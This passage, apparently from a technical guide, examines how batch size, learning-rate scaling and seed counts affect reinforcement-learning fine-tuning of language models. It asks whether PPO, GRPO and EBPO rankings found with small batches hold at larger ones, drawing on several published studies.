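Runs with smaller batches scored higher early in training but finished lower. Given the 2-point margin of error, the final scores for batch sizes of 512 and 768 are indistinguishable, but the score for 2,048 is clearly higher. Khatri and colleagues also report that on other benchmarks, smaller-batch runs stopped improving early, while their held-out accuracy was still rising.

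The smaller batch kept its lead for a long time, though. For starting pass rates between 0 and 40%, the fitted curves for batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 cross somewhere between 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours, which would take more than three years on one GPU. On these curves, the smaller batch does better within any budget a single-GPU experimenter is likely to have.

The learning rate may explain part of the difference. Khatri and colleagues give only one value, 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the batch of 768, and don't mention adjusting it. The square-root rule would raise it to 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ at 2,048. If they left it unchanged, the large batch would have learned more slowly per response for that reason alone. The weights would also have moved less in total, which might have made long training more stable. In that case, a lower learning rate could raise the ceiling for small batches too.

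A study from Meta is much more worrying for anyone with a small GPU. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models to detect policy violations. They measured the share of violations a model finds when its threshold is set so that 90% of the items it flags are real violations. This share was 0.18 with a batch of 128, 0.81 with 1,024, and 0.85 with both 2,048 and 4,096. They recommend a batch of at least 1,024.

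However, Liu, Lu and colleagues don't state the learning rate, the number of updates or the total amount of data for these four runs. If every run made the same number of updates, the run with a batch of 1,024 used eight times as much data as the run with a batch of 128. That could matter a lot, because in another of their experiments the same score rose sharply when the training data doubled from 1.2 to 2.4 billion tokens. If the total data was the same and the learning rate stayed fixed, the run with the smallest batch had a learning rate 2.8 times what the square-root rule would give.

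The score is also unusually sensitive. On a different moderation task, changing only how the model reported its confidence raised the score from 0.05 to 0.59, while a measure covering all thresholds rose from 0.77 to 0.89. The jump from 0.18 to 0.81 could therefore exaggerate the difference between the models. The result is a reason to test larger batches on such tasks, but it doesn't show that 128 responses per update are too few.

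### Below 512 responses, and with LoRA

The smallest batch in the GRPO sweep on the 30-billion-parameter model is 512 responses per update, and the smallest in the PPO sweep is 256. The single-GPU runs described earlier used 12 to 48. Applying the square-root rule to those runs means extrapolating to batches 10 to 40 times smaller than the smallest in the GRPO sweep.

*Two Clocks* provides some evidence in between, because its smallest rollout batch gave updates of 64 responses. Under the rule, runs with updates of 64 and 192 responses learned about equally fast per response. One run without clipping used updates of only 32 responses and failed after 34,000 responses, compared with the law's prediction of about 25,000. But these small updates came from rollout batches of 512 responses, each split into 8 or 16 updates, so the model generated new responses much less often than it would in a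 run that samples only 32 or 64 at a time.

For a cut from 1,024 responses to 16, the rule gives one-eighth of the original learning rate, which is a reasonable first guess but not a tested setting. In theory, the rule should work better for shrinking batches than for growing them, because it assumes that noise dominates the gradient, which is even more true at 16 responses than at 512. But the theory also treats each update as a small step with a typical amount of noise. With 16 responses to hard prompts, some updates have no reward gradient and others depend on a single right answer. AdamW's running averages also cover far fewer responses.

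None of the four papers reports results with LoRA, which many single-GPU runs use. The argument for the square-root rule doesn't depend on which weights are trained, so the same ratio is a sensible starting point when changing the batch size of a LoRA run. The reference learning rate has to come from a LoRA run, because LoRA usually works best with a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. The curvature may also differ, which would change the critical batch.

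The experimenter can replace some of this guesswork with a short test that tries the learning rate the rule gives, half that rate and double it, then compares the three runs after the same number of responses. The comparison should continue well past the first improvement, because the small-batch runs that collapsed in *Two Clocks* had been ahead earlier in training.

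## Do method rankings from small batches hold at larger ones?

The ranking of PPO and GRPO often changes with batch size. The most direct evidence comes from *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, which compares the two in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Wei and colleagues varied the response batch B by factors of four. PPO usually led when B was small, and GRPO caught up or overtook it when B was large.

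### PPO against GRPO from 4 to 4,096 responses

The math runs trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 10,000 problems with 0/1 rewards. PPO sampled one response per prompt. GRPO's group size was the square root of B, capped at 16, so each group had 2 responses at B = 4 and 4 responses at B = 16.

Wei and colleagues also varied how much PPO relies on its critic by setting λ to 1 − 1/(αH) for a response of H tokens. At the first token of a long response, the final reward then has a weight of about e^(−1/α) in the advantage, which is almost zero for α = 0.1, 14% for α = 0.5 and 51% for α = 1.5. The critic's predictions at later tokens make up the rest. The table shows mean accuracy, in percent, on five math benchmarks over three runs with different random seeds.

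| Responses per update (B) | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

The best PPO version leads GRPO by 2.7 points at B = 4 and by 1.9 points at B = 16, but GRPO leads or ties every PPO version at B = 1,024 and B = 4,096.

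The ranking of PPO versions also changes with batch size. The version that relies most on the critic does as well as the other two with 64 responses per update, but with 1,024 it is 1.8 points behind the version with α = 0.5. An experimenter who tuned λ at B = 64 would have had no reason to avoid the version that relies most on the critic.

Zero-variance groups, which give GRPO no reward gradient, probably explain part of its weakness at B = 4. PPO gets a gradient from every response. Before training, the model solved about 15% of held-out problems from the same dataset. At that average pass rate, at most 26% of pairs of responses contain one right and one wrong answer, so at least 55% of GRPO updates with two pairs would have no reward gradient at the start of training.

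In a second set of runs, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model solved tasks by running commands in a terminal over up to 64 turns. The best PPO version led GRPO by 4.7 points with 128 responses per update and by 5.9 points with 512. With 2,048, all three methods scored within 0.6 points of one another.

Most of the 1,200 runs trained tiny networks to control a simulated pendulum or a running robot called HalfCheetah. In these runs, GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, and every update had the same length. RLOO would have made identical updates, because its constant factor G/(G − 1) has no effect when the length is fixed, so these runs also compare PPO with RLOO. At the largest batch sizes, the method without a critic led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons.

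When episodes were longer, the ranking of methods reversed at larger batch sizes. In the pendulum task, GRPO overtook PPO with α = 0.1 at a batch size of 4 when episodes lasted 5 steps, at 256 when they lasted 25, and at 65,536 when they lasted 200. On HalfCheetah with 200-step episodes, the two PPO versions that rely less on the critic still led at a batch size of 65,536.

### Where two gradient estimates cross

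AdamW largely ignores the length of the gradient, so Wei and colleagues compare directions. They measure the cosine of the angle between a batch's gradient and the true gradient, which is 1 if both point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Their approximation for the expected cosine is

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here c is the cosine between the method's average gradient and the true gradient, and ν is the method's noise scale. With B responses, noise adds ν/B times the average gradient's squared length to the squared length of the batch gradient, but on average it adds nothing in the true direction. A larger batch reduces the noise, so the batch gradient's cosine with the true gradient rises toward c but can't exceed it.

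RLOO and Dr. GRPO have c = 1 because their average gradients point exactly along the true one. Ordinary GRPO is usually somewhat below 1, since dividing by σ reweights the prompts. PPO loses alignment when it relies on an inaccurate critic, but the critic can also reduce its noise. If PPO has both the lower c and sufficiently lower noise, the two cosines are equal at

B* = (c²ₚ × ν_G − c²_G × νₚ) / (c²_G − c²ₚ)

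where the subscripts p and G stand for PPO and GRPO.

Suppose GRPO without the division has c = 1 and a noise scale of 2,000, close to the 1,949 measured on HalfCheetah with 25 steps. Suppose PPO with heavy reliance on its critic has c = 0.8 and a noise scale of 500. Then

B* = (0.64 × 2,000 − 1 × 500) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 2,170

PPO's gradient is better than GRPO's only in batches of fewer than about 2,170 responses. If PPO relied less on its critic, with c = 0.98 and a noise scale of 1,500, this threshold would rise to about 10,600. The table gives the expected cosines for these invented PPO values.

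| Responses per update (B) | GRPO | PPO, heavy reliance | PPO, light reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 64 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 1,024 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 4,096 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 16,384 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

With light reliance, the methods perform almost equally on both sides of the crossover, so they would appear tied in training. This matches the math results, where the PPO version with α = 0.1 was the only one that GRPO clearly overtook.

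Doubling both noise scales doubles B*. Wei and colleagues prove that the noise scale has an upper bound proportional to response length, provided the true gradient doesn't shrink as responses get longer. So when a large laboratory uses bigger batches and longer responses than a single-GPU experimenter, the bigger batches favor GRPO, but the longer responses may favor PPO.

In the control tasks, the formula predicted measured cosines with a median error of 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on the pendulum. But PPO had the lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons on HalfCheetah, so the expected trade-off didn't always appear. Wei and colleagues didn't test whether the formula predicts the crossover in language-model training. Measuring c requires a very accurate reference gradient, which took about two million episodes in the control tasks. An experimenter with one GPU probably can't use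 the formula to locate a crossover, though they can use it to understand one.

### Doubts about PPO's small-batch lead

In the language-model runs, Wei and colleagues kept the model's learning rate at 10⁻⁶ for every batch size and tuned only the critic's. The square-root rule would make the model's rate 32 times as high at 4,096 responses as at 4. If 10⁻⁶ is too high at B = 4, it would probably hurt the method with noisier gradients more, which could exaggerate PPO's lead. Nobody has rerun the comparison with a separate learning rate for each method and batch size.

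The number of updates was also fixed at 800 for every math run, which used 3,200 responses at B = 4 and 3.3 million at B = 4,096. The small-batch results therefore describe the first stage of learning. An experimenter with one GPU could continue a run with 16 responses per update for many thousands of updates, and GRPO might have caught up by then at the same batch size.

PPO also had a head start because its critic learned from 3,200 base-model responses before training, as many as the whole run at B = 4 used. For the terminal agents, the critic first learned from 16,000 responses, while the smallest run used 25,600. PPO with α = 0.5 at B = 128 matched GRPO at B = 512 in an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Adding the roughly 50 GPU-hours of critic training that this estimate excludes brings PPO to about 141, still less than half of GRPO's total.

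The critic could see information hidden from the model: the correct answer and a worked solution in math, and the grading tests for the terminal agents. When Wei and colleagues trained a math critic without this information, using α = 1.5, average benchmark accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points for batches from 16 to 4,096. They didn't repeat this check at B = 4, with the other values of α, or for the terminal agents.

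The 2.7-point lead comes from comparing GRPO with the best of three PPO versions. This favors PPO because the highest of three noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. Against PPO with α = 1.5 alone, GRPO trailed by 1.2 points at B = 4 and 1.0 at B = 16. For the terminal agents, each method had only one training run per batch size, and the reported errors come from repeated evaluations of the same trained model, so they leave out differences between training runs.

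In the earlier example, PPO fit on the 24 GB card only with LoRA. The math comparison used two to eight H100s per run and doesn't show how well PPO would do with LoRA, so PPO's lead, even if it is real, may not hold on the smaller card.

### Ties and wins that come from small groups

Comparisons with few samples per prompt can mislead even when none of the methods uses a critic. With 2 or 3 samples per prompt and 0/1 rewards, GRPO, RLOO and Dr. GRPO are essentially the same method, so a tie between them is no evidence of how they would compare with 16.

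In this case, the methods may also tie with larger groups. Khatri and colleagues compared dividing advantages by each group's standard deviation, dividing them by the whole batch's standard deviation, and not dividing them at all. With groups of 16 responses and 768 responses per update, all three performed similarly. But only larger runs can show whether a tie found in small batches holds at larger sizes.

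Other methods win at small group sizes because they repair a problem that larger groups mostly don't have. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EBPO*, replace GRPO's group mean with a mixture of that mean and the model's average reward over all earlier prompts:

baseline = (1 − S) × group mean + S × overall mean

S = (s²/G) / (s²/G + τ²)

Here s² is the variance of individual rewards and τ² is the variance of the group means. If s² is 0.25 and τ² is 0.1, the overall mean has a weight of 24% with groups of 8 and 7% with groups of 32. Mixing in the overall mean also gives groups with only wrong answers a nonzero advantage before the method rescales advantages across the batch.

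The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Both methods saw the training problems sorted by topic.

| Group size G | EBPO | GRPO | EBPO's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.4 | 58.7 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 65.5 | 54.3 | 11.3 |
| 16 | 64.6 | 63.2 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 62.4 | 62.9 | −0.5 |

Han and colleagues emphasize the lead of 11.28 points at G = 8, but it shrinks to 1.5 points at G = 16, and GRPO is slightly ahead at G = 32. We would expect this from a method that makes up for small groups, so a ranking from G = 8 would be a poor guide to a run with G = 32.

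But the size of the gap at G = 8 is doubtful. GRPO scored 4.5 points lower with groups of 8 than with groups of 4, although larger groups should give it a better baseline. The most likely explanation is an unlucky training run. Han and colleagues repeated each evaluation 32 times, but this only makes the score of one trained model more precise. If GRPO with groups of 8 had scored halfway between its results for 4 and 16, EBPO's lead would have been 4.6 points.

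The result at G = 32 may also be unreliable. Two of the five benchmark scores in EBPO's average are identical to scores listed for a 14-billion-parameter model at G = 4, which suggests a copying error.

Sorting the problems by topic also matters for EBPO. With shuffled problems and groups of 4, EBPO averaged 60.0 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 59.9 for the 14-billion one, while GRPO with sorted problems averaged 58.7 and 59.9. Mixing in the overall mean may therefore help little unless recent prompts resemble the current one.

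### When shorter runs predict longer ones

Small experiments can still be informative about large ones. The S-shaped curves that Khatri and colleagues fit to their runs give the pass rate R after a computing time C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the midpoint and b sets how steeply the curve rises. The fitting program tries ceilings from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005, together with 100 midpoints. For each pair, it finds the best b, then keeps the combination with the smallest squared error.

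Curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of stable runs closely matched the next 8,000. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours also predicted the following 50,000.

The curve separates how fast a method learns from how good it eventually gets, which a single score can't do. For example, raising the limit on response length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens moved the midpoint from 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours but raised the ceiling from 61.0% to 64.5%. For starting pass rates between 0 and 40%, the two curves cross between 28,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours, so a comparison that stopped before the crossing would have favored the shorter limit.

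Batch size caused the same kind of reversal, as the previous section described. Khatri and colleagues found that most changes to the algorithm, including how advantages are normalized and how the loss is averaged, affected speed more than the ceiling. The clearest exceptions were the type of loss and the precision of the logits. In an early version of the recipe, computing the logits with 4-byte numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

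Two other losses, GSPO and CISPO, also had clearly higher ceilings than DAPO's loss. GSPO computes one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. CISPO caps each token's ratio but keeps every token's gradient.

These differences depended on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues took the finished recipe and reversed one choice at a time, all the ceilings were within about 2 points. DAPO's loss now reached roughly the same level as CISPO, but more slowly. The more precise logits made little difference, though they helped again on a larger model. So a method that wins in one training recipe may tie in another, even at the same batch size.

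Short runs also miss failures that appear late in training. A GRPO recipe modeled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more responses hit the length limit. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with a batch of 768 typically became unstable when 10–15% of responses were cut off, so this share is worth logging in a small run.

However, the "small" runs in this work lasted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours and used 768 responses per update. The curve fitting skips roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress follows a different pattern. That much training would take about two months on one of the study's GB200s, and longer on a slower GPU. Many single-GPU experiments end before the fitted part of the curve begins. The successful predictions also go from a shorter run to a longer one with the same settings, not from a small batch to a large one.

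### How many seeds does a 2-point difference need?

Two runs of the same method differ because the prompts arrive in a different order and the model samples different responses. If s is the standard deviation of final accuracy between such runs and d is the true difference between two methods, the number of seeds each method needs is roughly

n = 15.7 × (s/d)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table uses a slightly more exact calculation, which accounts for s being estimated from the same few runs.

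| Standard deviation between runs | Seeds per method, 2-point difference | Seeds per method, 1-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3 | 6 |
| 1 point | 6 | 17 |
| 2 points | 17 | 64 |

Combined across the four methods, the standard errors that Wei and colleagues report for math imply a standard deviation of about 1.3 points at B = 4, 0.6 at B = 16 and 0.2 to 0.5 for larger batches. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 8 seeds per method at B = 4 and 3 at B = 16. The smallest batches therefore need the most seeds, at least when every run makes the same number of updates.

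These figures are for an average over five benchmarks, with several responses per problem. On AMC23 alone, which has 40 problems, the standard deviation at B = 4 is about 2.3 points, and detecting a 2-point difference would take around 22 seeds. An experimenter limited to three runs per method should therefore evaluate on many problems and choose the main score before looking at the results.

Three seeds are also too few to estimate the noise well. Wei and colleagues count a method as leading if the gap is more than twice its standard error. With three seeds per method, the gap between two equally good methods would exceed that threshold about 12% of the time, rather than the roughly 5% expected with many seeds. The math table contains 18 comparisons between PPO and GRPO, so one or two small leads could easily be due to chance. The larger leads at B = 4 and B = 16 are more than three standard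 errors, and they fit the overall trend.

A setting with little effect can seem important when each value is tested in only one run. Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025) used GRPO in *GuirlVG* to train a model to find the right button or field in a screenshot. Accuracy was 87.4% with 6 samples per prompt and 83.9% with 8. They call the drop counterintuitive and conclude that training is sensitive to seemingly minor changes.

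The gap could also be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why going from 6 to 8 should do so much harm, and the paper gives only one value for each setting. If the standard deviation between runs were 2 points, two runs with equally good settings would differ by at least 3.5 points about one time in five. If it were 1 point, they would differ by that much about one time in 75. Without repeated runs, we can't tell which case applies.

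### Would a reward model change the ranking?

All the language-model comparisons in this section use rewards that a program can check. A reward model's scores rarely tie, so using one would remove one likely cause of PPO's lead at B = 4 in math. But PPO might still lead, because GRPO with very small groups exaggerates tiny differences between scores.

A related problem appeared in the control tasks, where rewards are also continuous. GRPO with and without division by the standard deviation scored within 0.003 of each other (on a scale from 0 to 1) at nearly every setting. The exception was the pendulum with 25 steps, where dividing made GRPO worse as the batch grew. Some groups in that task had almost identical rewards, and the division gives them as much weight as groups with real differences. In one run, the standard deviation at the 95th percentile of groups was 22 times that at the 5th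 percentile early on and 657 times later.

With 0/1 rewards and groups of up to 16, the standard deviations of groups containing both rewards differ by a factor of about two at most, so a tie between GRPO and RLOO in math doesn't imply a tie with a reward model. Experimenters who want to align a model with human preferences should repeat the comparison with a reward model. They should judge the results by something other than that model's score, since training can exploit its errors.

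### Testing a ranking at four times the batch

An experimenter with one GPU can test whether a ranking holds by repeating the comparison with four times as many responses per update. This takes no extra memory if the responses are generated in rounds and the gradients are accumulated. The repeat needs to include only the two leading methods. The table shows an example for PPO and GRPO, where η is the learning rate that worked best for each method in the first comparison.

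| Setting | First comparison | Check |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, prompts × responses | 4 × 4 | 16 × 4 |
| PPO, prompts × responses | 16 × 1 | 64 × 1 |
| Micro-batch | 4 | 4 |
| Accumulation steps | 4 | 16 |
| Updates | 2,000 | 500 |
| Total responses | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Learning rates to try | η | η, 2η and 4η |

The total number of responses stays the same, so each run takes about as long as before. The square-root rule gives a new learning rate of 2η. Each method needs its own small search around that value, because the best rate for PPO may be too high for GRPO. After choosing a rate, the experimenter should run new seeds and leave the trial runs out of the final average, because the best trial probably scored a little high by chance.

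In this example, the check keeps GRPO's group size at 4 and changes only the number of prompts, which suits a comparison with PPO. If the leading method is designed to fix a problem caused by small groups, as EBPO is, a better check is to keep 4 prompts and raise the group size to 16. Changing the number of prompts would leave that problem in place, so we would learn little about whether the method's lead holds with larger groups.

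Both versions of the check should log the share of zero-variance groups, counting all-right and all-wrong groups separately. Suppose a new method leads GRPO by 3 points with groups of 4, when 60% of groups have zero variance, and by 0.5 points with groups of 16, when 30% do. The lead with groups of 4 then probably came from avoiding zero-variance groups, and using larger groups might work as well. If the share falls and the lead stays the same, the method is more likely to have another advantage. PPO runs should also log the critic's average prediction error, because if the critic is still improving when the run ends, the run may have been too short for a fair comparison.

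A reversal at the larger batch is strong evidence that the ranking depends on batch size, provided there are enough seeds. An unchanged ranking is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because when both batches are far below the noise scale, a fourfold increase barely changes the relative quality of the two gradients. In the worked example with heavy reliance on the critic, PPO's expected cosine is 1.58 times GRPO's at B = 16 and 1.53 times at B = 64, but GRPO overtakes PPO at about B = 2,170.

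A third set of runs at B = 256 extends the range of batch sizes for the same number of responses, though each run makes only 125 updates. In the example, the ratio falls to 1.38, a change that would be easier to notice.

Measuring how a lead changes with batch size takes more runs than confirming which method leads. In the math results of Wei and colleagues, PPO with α = 0.5 led by 1.9 points at B = 16 but only 0.8 at B = 64. Given the noise in those runs, detecting a change of that size would take about 8 seeds per method at each batch size, or 32 runs in total. With three seeds per method, the check can detect a large reversal but would usually miss a slowly shrinking lead.
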